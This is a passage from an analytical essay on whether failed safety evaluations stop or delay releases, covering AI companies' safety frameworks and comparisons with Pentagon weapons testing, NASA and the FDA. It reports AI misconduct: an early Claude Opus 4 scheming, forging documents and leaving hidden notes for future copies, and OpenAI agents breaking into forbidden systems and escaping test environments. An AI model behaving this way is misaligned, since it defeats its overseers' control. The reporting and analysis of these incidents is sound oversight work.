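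The clause relies on the marginal-risk argument that also appears in Anthropic's policy. Suppose the first such model raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack from 1 to 6 percent, and each later one adds one percentage point. The second company can truthfully call its contribution small. But if four companies reason this way, together they add 4 points, nearly as much as the first company's 5. A single careless developer could therefore weaken everyone else's rules. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The company justified Astra's release by its safeguards, not by the clause.

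OpenAI announced another revision of its framework in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it found that Astra might be Critical. It said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as deployment. Most of the existing document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company tightened its practices before it changed the text. It described its current protections in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, but by early December it did not appear to have published a new version.

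A safety framework also depends on the people who apply it. In 2023, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for the technical work and for maintaining the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

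Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

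Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. In an appendix, the company makes some of its remaining commitments depend on its competitors, including how far ahead of them it is and how well they protect their models. It also committed to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to have outsiders review some of the reports. These commitments make its reasoning easier to criticize, but the company can still release a model after a critical review.

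Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. Anthropic (2026) wrote that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than expected, and that the industry had not come to agree about the risks as the company had hoped. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

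Many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The criticism is strong because the promise to pause mattered only if safety work fell behind while rivals kept developing AI, and Anthropic withdrew it because of that kind of competition.

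Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which by July 8, 2026 had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many versions, so readers can see what changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A few weeks later, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the second of these thresholds. The new wording may be better, but a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it makes its judgment harder to trust.

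### Results before and after safeguards

A company needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests with the safeguards show what an ordinary user can get from the model, and tests without them show what someone could do with it if the safeguards failed. Publishing only one set of results can mislead readers.

OpenAI asked its models to create proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate how an attacker could use a software flaw. With the usual safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5 percent. With looser safeguards, which OpenAI offers to approved cybersecurity defenders, Astra completed 92 percent and Sol 90 percent. The scores under the usual safeguards understate Astra's skill and could make it look less capable than Sol. Anyone who gets around the safeguards, steals the model or obtains special access dishonestly could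 still use that skill. Most users, however, can do far less than the scores under the looser safeguards suggest.

A model's underlying capability still matters when its refusal rate is high. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual risk is probably lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI runs monitors that could catch the attacker.

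Companies also run models without some of their usual protections. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers in July 2026 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. It later recreated part of that situation with the safeguards set to observation only. Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

Anthropic releases the same model as Fable, which has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. Anthropic's September system card states which form each test used. The form matters because Anthropic thought the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Tests of Fable alone might not have revealed that.

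A company can also leave the most capable version of a model out of its published results. gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), an AI-generated article based on a LessWrong post, claims that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest version of a model it released in March. The source is weak, and a missing system card does not prove that OpenAI ran no tests. But if the claim is correct, readers had to infer the stronger version's risk from tests of a weaker one.

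### The case for flexible thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first thresholds in 2023 for models that did not yet exist, so the thresholds were partly guesses. A company that refused to revise them could withhold harmless models or release dangerous ones that its old tests missed. As with drug trials, a company deserves more trust if it makes such changes before it sees the results, as OpenAI did with its biology tests, than if it explains a disputed rule on launch day.

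Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is also serious. If a careful company stops and careless ones take its customers and researchers, the world may become less safe. But this depends on whether rivals would continue at full speed, and on whether the careful company makes them safer by continuing too. Anthropic cannot establish either point by itself, and OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training in 2026 was too short to test either. Even a careless company can use the same argument if it thinks a competitor is worse.

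The best evidence for using judgment comes from cases where it led to more caution than a strict rule would have. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, but treated it as High anyway, Fortune reported. OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Later evidence was still mixed. Astra broke into a widely used browser without human guidance, but in tests by Irregular, an outside company, it solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges and did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to choose the lower rating could have cited Irregular's result.

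A company can be cautious in rating a model without being cautious about what follows from the rating. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating that it could have argued against, then interpreted the rating's consequences narrowly enough to release the model without the disputed safeguards.

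## Cases in which a bad evaluation stopped or delayed a release

Outsiders know how OpenAI handled GPT-5.3-Codex because the company released the model and a watchdog group objected. Many of the best-documented overrides became known in a similar way. Government investigators obtained internal records after Challenger broke apart and after the Phoenix payroll system failed to pay people correctly. Governments don't investigate when a company quietly cancels a product, or when a manager ignores a failed test and nothing goes wrong.

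This selection problem can make overrides look far more common and more dangerous than they are. Suppose the organizations in some industry get 1,000 negative results. They stop the release 700 times and override the result 300 times. Thirty of the overrides cause serious harm, and investigators or reporters uncover 20 of those. Outsiders learn of only 1 percent of the stopped releases (7 cases) and 1 percent of the harmless overrides (about 3 cases). The public then knows of 30 cases, and 23 of them (77 percent) are overrides, although the true share is 30 percent. Of the 23 known overrides, 20 (87 percent) caused serious harm, compared with 30 of all 300 (10 percent).

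If the organizations had instead overridden 700 of the 1,000 results, with the same rates of harm and discovery, overrides would make up about 95 percent of the known cases. Famous failures would make up most of the known cases in either industry, so they are useful for studying how overrides happen but not for estimating how common overrides are.

Drug development is a partial exception, because researchers can count the projects that did not advance. Of the 122 cancer drugs in Guedj and Scharfstein's sample that entered Phase II within two years, only 30 went on to Phase III within three years. Companies ended some of the other projects for financial or commercial reasons, but probably ended many because of bad results. Independent monitoring boards also sometimes halt trials partway. AI companies don't publish comparable lists of models they decided not to release. The few stopped releases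 that outsiders hear about are a biased sample, since a company has good reason to publicize one that makes it look careful.

### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity long before it tested Astra. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

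On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the finding on August 7 and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began using software tools to monitor all use of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release.

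On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The two-week pause covered the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

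Meanwhile, because Astra might have learned about the flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began 27 days after the first announcement, on September 3. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially limit the model to businesses so they could address their vulnerabilities. OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to add approved defenders later. It warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate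 work.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's framework had required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the company paused only part of the work on Astra. Some training and testing continued in August because it met the new requirements, which OpenAI was still working out and putting in place.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise to halt because the duty began only with a definite finding. On August 7 it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it settled the question on September 1, it had safeguards that it considered sufficient. But that reading would make the promise nearly worthless, because a company could keep developing a model for as long as it remained unsure. The framework also called for "extreme caution" with models that were forecast to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI's partial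 pause fits that instruction better than it fits the promise to halt.

Halting development could mean stopping all work on a model or only the work that is not yet secure. A complete halt would have prevented staff from testing Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI moved safety work into the more secure environments first. The framework did not mention this sensible exception.

OpenAI did not meet its April 2025 expectation that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios reported that it was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026.

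### Did the threshold cause the delay?

On the favorable reading, a written threshold worked as intended. OpenAI paused because of a doubt, without waiting for proof, and told the public within a day. It did so while preparing for an expected stock market listing, and its main rival, Anthropic, did not join it. Anthropic said on August 14 that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

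On the skeptical reading, the threshold mattered because the July attack on Hugging Face had already made it harder to carry on. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it tightened its controls after the attack and reached its conclusion about Astra "soon after". The two-week training pause also followed the attack. OpenAI has not said when the pause began, so some or all of it may have come before the Astra finding. Earlier in the week of that finding, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

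The attack had been expensive as well as embarrassing. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The attack made OpenAI's leaders less like the insulated manager in the earlier example, because they now bore more of the consequences of a mistake. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but acknowledged that the incident had made the work more urgent.

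Both readings are probably right about different measures. The attack better explains the two-week pause and much of the security work across the company's research, while the threshold better explains the measures aimed at Astra, such as the public warning, extra monitoring and restricted access. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have applied the threshold as firmly without the attack. In February, before the attack, it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and released it under its own reading of what that rating required. The comparison is loose because the High threshold requires less than the Critical one, but it is a reason not to attribute those measures to the threshold alone.

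The delay may also have done little to slow OpenAI's overall progress. OpenAI said in September that it had been training a new and much stronger internal model since August 28, the day it restarted the large run. By September 5, a swarm of agents using that model had solved a famous mathematical problem. Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that such pauses will not mean much if a company can get a generation ahead of Astra within days. That argument is weaker against pausing to make time for repairs, because better isolation and monitoring are useful however quickly the next model arrives.

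A more serious objection is that delaying a release does not prevent harm during testing. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. As part of its response, OpenAI now requires a new Astra model to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

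### Meta's unreleased chatbot

Meta's case became public through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused the company of failing to protect children on its platforms. At the trial in February 2026, the state called Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, who presented the results of Meta's internal red teaming from June 2025. A Meta chatbot had failed 66.8 percent of the tests involving child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent of those involving sex crimes, violent crimes and hate speech, and 54.8 percent of those involving suicide and self-harm.

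Early press coverage left the impression that children had been using this chatbot. Meta replied that the tests had raised concerns and that it had therefore never launched the product. By that account, the evaluation worked as it should, and the state was using it as evidence against the company that ran it. Companies that expect this may test less or write less down.

Meta's explanation is plausible, since a failure rate of two in three is hard to dismiss, even when testers are trying to provoke failures. But the explanation comes from a company defending itself in court. A product can miss its launch for several reasons, and the figures don't show which was decisive. Stopping one product is also weak evidence about the chatbots Meta did release. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

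### An early version of Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic gave an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release this version, either to the public or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. In some tests, the model forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card when it launched Claude Opus 4 that May.

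Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to a fault it had also seen in its own tests. The early version was too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Many of Apollo's tests used such instructions, for example telling the model to pursue a goal no matter what. Anthropic found it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this obedience. It trained the model further and reported seeing nothing as concerning in the final version under similar instructions.

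The warning therefore stopped a version of the model, but there is no public evidence that it delayed the product. It came while the model was still in training, when Anthropic could fix the fault without moving an announced date. The retest was the weak point, because Apollo looked only briefly at a newer version, which was still not the final one. The evidence that the fix had worked therefore came mainly from Anthropic. Apollo's recommendation was also only advisory.

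### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a computer model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The Netherlands had recently been through a scandal in which its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the city set out to build a fair system. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out nationality and gender. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

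When developers tested the first version, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. They greatly reduced the difference by giving some past cases more weight in training. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023, and it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

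The city dropped Smart Check in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. It gave the model and its data to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, who published their account in 2025. The model was both biased and no more accurate than the staff, so the pilot doesn't show whether the city would have given up a biased model that caught more fraud. That decision would have been harder, and closer to the one British police faced over facial recognition. Dropping the model also did not guarantee fair treatment, because caseworkers choosing whom to investigate can be biased too.

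### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Threshold named beforehand | Result | When outsiders learned of it | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Yes, in a published framework | Test scores and expert judgment | The next day | About four weeks' delay |
| Meta's chatbot | None known | 66.8% failure on child exploitation tests | Eight months later, in court | Unknown |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | None known | Outside evaluator's advice against release | At the launch of the final version | More training |
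| Smart Check | General aims of fairness and accuracy | Error rates for different groups | During and after the project | Caseworkers continued as before |

Only Astra had a published threshold that called for a specific response, so a bad result can evidently stop a release without one. A threshold is also not sufficient, since Mulloy repeatedly waived the O-ring launch constraint. Outside scrutiny does not seem to have been necessary either, if Meta's account is correct, because the public knew nothing about its chatbot when the company held it back.

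In all four cases, the people in charge were free to stop the release. None had to meet a deadline set by someone more powerful, as CMS did with HealthCare.gov. But this freedom is common, so finding it in all four cases is weak evidence that it affected the decisions. If 80 percent of organizations with a bad test result had it, four picked at random would all have it 41 percent of the time, even if it made no difference.

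The consequences of stopping also seem to have been tolerable in at least three of the cases. This reasoning may be circular, because the best evidence that an organization could tolerate the consequences is that it did stop. If OpenAI had released Astra in early August, its leaders would probably have described a month's delay as a serious competitive loss, and outsiders would have found that easy to believe.

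These four cases were chosen because the release stopped, so they can suggest explanations but can't test them without similar cases in which the release went ahead. One such case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI was free to stop and could easily have waited a week, but its testers had only a feeling that something was off, whereas Meta and Amsterdam had failure rates. A measurable result may therefore make stopping easier, although the executives in charge of Phoenix also had plenty of numbers and went ahead.

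## What independent testers, regulators and monitoring boards have achieved

The executives in charge of Phoenix could go ahead after failed tests because nobody outside the project had both the information and the power to stop them. In some fields, outsiders have a formal role in the decision. The Pentagon's independent tester must report before full production begins but cannot prevent it. The FDA can keep a drug off the market. Many medical trials have a board of outside experts who watch the results as they come in and apply stopping rules written before the trial began.

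### The Pentagon's tester

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons. The director's office (DOT&E) oversees operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat.

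The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* forbids operational testing of a major weapon until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has approved the test plan in writing. After the test, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the limited early output, until the secretary of defense and the congressional defense committees have the report. The report does not have to be favorable, so the director can block a test by rejecting its plan but cannot block further production by finding the weapon ineffective.

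The law also guards against some of the problems that weakened the warnings about Phoenix. Congress must receive the report in exactly the form the secretary received it, so nobody can change a red rating to green before it reaches Congress. The manufacturer's employees generally may not take part in the test.

Independent testing finds faults that developers miss. Thomas Christie, the director of DOT&E, wrote in the *Director's Introduction* to its fiscal 2004 report that reliability appeared two to four times worse in operational tests than in development tests.

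A system is effective if it can carry out its missions, and suitable if troops can keep it working, which depends on reliability, maintenance and training. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 89 of 167 systems (53 percent) as effective and 77 of 159 (48 percent) as suitable over fiscal years 2016 to 2024. The others fell short wholly or in part. In fiscal 2025, 4 of 11 were effective and 3 of 13 were suitable, but these are too few systems to show that weapons are getting worse. If the underlying rates had stayed the same, chance would still produce effectiveness results this poor about one year in five and suitability results this poor about one year in 17.

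A bad report has often failed to stop a system, though the annual totals don't show how many of these systems went into full production anyway. Of the 14 systems Christie reported on before full-rate production in fiscal 2004, two were ineffective and seven unsuitable, and he warned that more unsuitable systems were going to the field. An early review of the office by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covered six weapons. That review, *Weapons Testing* (1988), concluded that the office had "minimal impact on major production decisions". GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) found in 13 case studies that the office made realistic and thorough testing more likely. This evidence is old, but it suggests that the office has improved testing more than production decisions.

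One reason may be that the tests come late. In 30 percent of the programs that went through operational testing in fiscal 2014, DOT&E found no significant problems beyond those already known. Managers also sometimes start the tests against advice. According to *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014), the Pentagon official responsible for developmental testing decided that four of seven programs should not enter operational testing, but they proceeded anyway.

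### The F-35

The law required the Pentagon to wait for DOT&E's report on the F-35 fighter before deciding on full-rate production. DOT&E delivered the classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. By then, Lockheed Martin had been building the aircraft for nearly 13 years and had delivered more than 990, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone*. The company was making 156 a year and told Janes (2024) that the approval would not change this rate.

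The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, the aircraft failed all but one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability, and its gun could not hit targets "because of design and installation issues". The Pentagon had blacked out the director's overall conclusions, so the public cannot tell whether it approved the F-35 despite an unfavorable verdict. GAO reports that the Pentagon judged the aircraft's performance and reliability acceptable.

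Congress was not well placed to object. POGO found that the staff of some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the report by October 2024. The law also gives Congress no set way to challenge a production decision except by withholding money.

The armed services applied a stronger check, because they could refuse delivery. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver F-35s with upgraded computers from July 2023, but the software did not work properly on them. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the services refused the aircraft for a year and the company had to park them. In July 2024, the services began accepting aircraft with software that lacked combat functions already available on older F-35s, so that pilots could at least train in them. DOT&E did not expect dedicated operational testing of the new version until about two years after these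 deliveries began.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field weapons quickly. He projected that the reorganization would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

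That argument has some merit, since troops waiting for a thoroughly tested weapon may have to fight with a worse one. But Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter that the Pentagon never gave Congress an analysis to justify the cuts. An earlier letter from the office cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system.

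GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions at DOT&E in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter cites a higher starting figure, 126, from the same audit. The number of programs DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, including some outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. But such a fault might take years to appear, and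 an office with fewer testers is less likely to find it.

The services may also be able to avoid DOT&E's oversight. Many new weapons are now bought through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which the law on DOT&E's oversight does not explicitly cover. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs on this route, and its staff worried that the services could use it to escape testing requirements.

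Congress responded with a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. But on July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). POGO replied that the law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online, and posted copies itself. The concern about adversaries is reasonable, but losing publicity matters a great deal to an office that can only advise, because Congress and the public need the same information to question a purchase.

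### NASA's technical authorities

NASA gave its independent engineers somewhat more power after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them. NASA had grown used to a fault that earlier flights had survived, as it had with Challenger's O-rings.

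The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled both its schedule and the waivers of its own safety requirements. The program had 3,233 waivers for parts and hazards in the most critical categories, and more than a third of them had gone ten years without review. The board recommended an independent authority to own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA's present system of separately funded technical authorities grew out of that recommendation.

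The system faced an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the shuttle but argued that if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery flew safely in July, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since shuttles had also returned safely before the Challenger accident.

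Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew about the objections and had to answer them. The new authority made his decision to override them visible but did not stop him.

More recent evidence is mixed. In June 2024, NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule after judging a small helium leak acceptable. More leaks appeared in flight, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA brought it back empty that September. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap and blamed failures of leadership as well as hardware. NASA had resisted Boeing over the return, when the crew could wait safely and had another way home, but it had been less cautious about the launch.

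### The FDA's veto

Since 1962, a company has had to show the FDA that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, before selling it in the United States. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, withheld US approval of thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. She received the application in 1960 and kept asking for better safety data. She had no proof that the drug injured babies before birth, but she didn't need any to withhold approval. Thalidomide was still unapproved in the United States in late 1961, when doctors elsewhere linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

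The FDA often declines to approve a new drug when a company first applies. Sacks and colleagues (2014) studied 302 applications for new kinds of drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them on the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the companies applied again, with a median delay of 435 days, and had not approved the other 80 by the end of the study.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its outside advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from 22 percent of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues (2023) examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved new drugs after 97 percent of favorable votes but withheld approval after only 67 percent of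 unfavorable ones, which makes it look more lenient.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until late 2022, by which time some companies had returned with better evidence. A drug that the FDA first rejected, as its advisers had voted, could therefore count as approved against their advice. The FDA also consulted its advisers less often, with drug committee meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

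### When senior officials overrule reviewers

In practice, the FDA's power to block a drug rests with the official who can sign its approval, and that official may disagree with the scientists who reviewed the drug. This happened with eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this fatal disease lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had tested it mainly in 12 boys. In a second small group, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal after 48 weeks.

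The FDA's advisers voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that Sarepta had not shown its drug worked. The agency's reviewers agreed, but Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug center, decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had supervised the review, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock. In September 2016, the FDA granted accelerated approval, the route it later used for aducanumab, because it judged that the extra dystrophin the drug produced was reasonably likely to help patients.

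In Woodcock's favor, the disease was fatal and the drug appeared fairly safe. But Unger considered the increase in dystrophin far too small to matter. A further trial was supposed to settle the question by 2021, but it ran years late. Meanwhile, Sarepta could sell the drug for around $300,000 a year per patient.

This happened again with Elevidys, Sarepta's $3.2 million gene therapy for the same disease. In June 2023, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for biological products, approved it for children aged four and five against the advice of the agency's reviewers. The outside advisers had voted 8 to 6 for approval. A placebo-controlled trial in 125 boys then missed its primary endpoint. In June 2024, Marks overruled three review teams and two senior officials to extend the approval to most patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. He relied on more favorable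 secondary results, such as how quickly boys could stand up.

In 2025, two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's drug Elevidys. In July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping the drug, and the company refused at first but agreed three days later. The FDA soon let shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November, it withdrew the approval for those who could not and required its strongest safety warning. These events show that the FDA's position is weaker after approval. A company has to wait for the agency before it can sell a drug, but once the drug is approved, the agency may have to persuade the company to stop or begin a formal process to withdraw it. The events don't prove that Elevidys is useless for younger boys.

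### Delays and wrongful rejections

Withholding a drug that works also does harm. If a drug would save 2,000 lives a year, a delay of 435 days, the median Sacks and colleagues found for drugs approved after a first refusal, would lead to about 2,400 deaths. If the FDA rejected the drug permanently, the deaths would continue every year, and nobody could identify the people it would have saved. Patients injured by an approved drug are easier to identify, so the public is more likely to blame officials for a bad approval than for a bad rejection. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, just as the insulated manager had a reason to take too much risk.

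The right balance between approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict the approval test should be to minimize the expected harm to patients from both mistakes. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in a trial. They found that the best figure was about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. These results depend on how the researchers valued the harms, but they show why one threshold may be too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

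To reduce delays, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in 1992 to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the agency agreed to review deadlines. Reviews became much faster. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely to later leave the market for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the pattern is real, deadlines can pressure a regulator much as a launch date pressures a company's testers.

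### Rejection letters and the position in 2026

Publicity makes it harder for a company to reinterpret a rejection. The FDA explains why it rejected a drug in a "complete response letter", which it used to keep confidential, so investors and patients often relied on the company's account. Lurie and colleagues at the FDA (2015) compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in 13 the release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients on the drug, but only one company disclosed this.

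In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 old letters. Most were about drugs it had since approved, so readers learned little about drugs still under dispute. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

The FDA still had its legal veto in 2026, but its leaders were changing the evidence they required. In February, they wrote that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough instead of two. If an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in two independent ones. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but the supporting evidence would have to provide the protection against ineffective drugs that the second trial had given.

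The agency could also be strict, but having a veto did not make it consistent. That same month, Moderna disclosed that the FDA had refused even to review its new flu vaccine because of the older vaccine Moderna had used for comparison in its trial. About a week later, the FDA agreed to review it.

### Why early looks need stricter limits

A data monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians from outside the company, can act before anyone applies for approval. In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, and the company doesn't see the results for each group. The board sees those results at intervals and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harmful, clearly beneficial or unlikely to succeed.

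Testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. If a drug has no effect and the board tests the accumulating data five times at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Early results come from few patients and vary widely, so a board that looks often enough may mistake random variation for a real effect.

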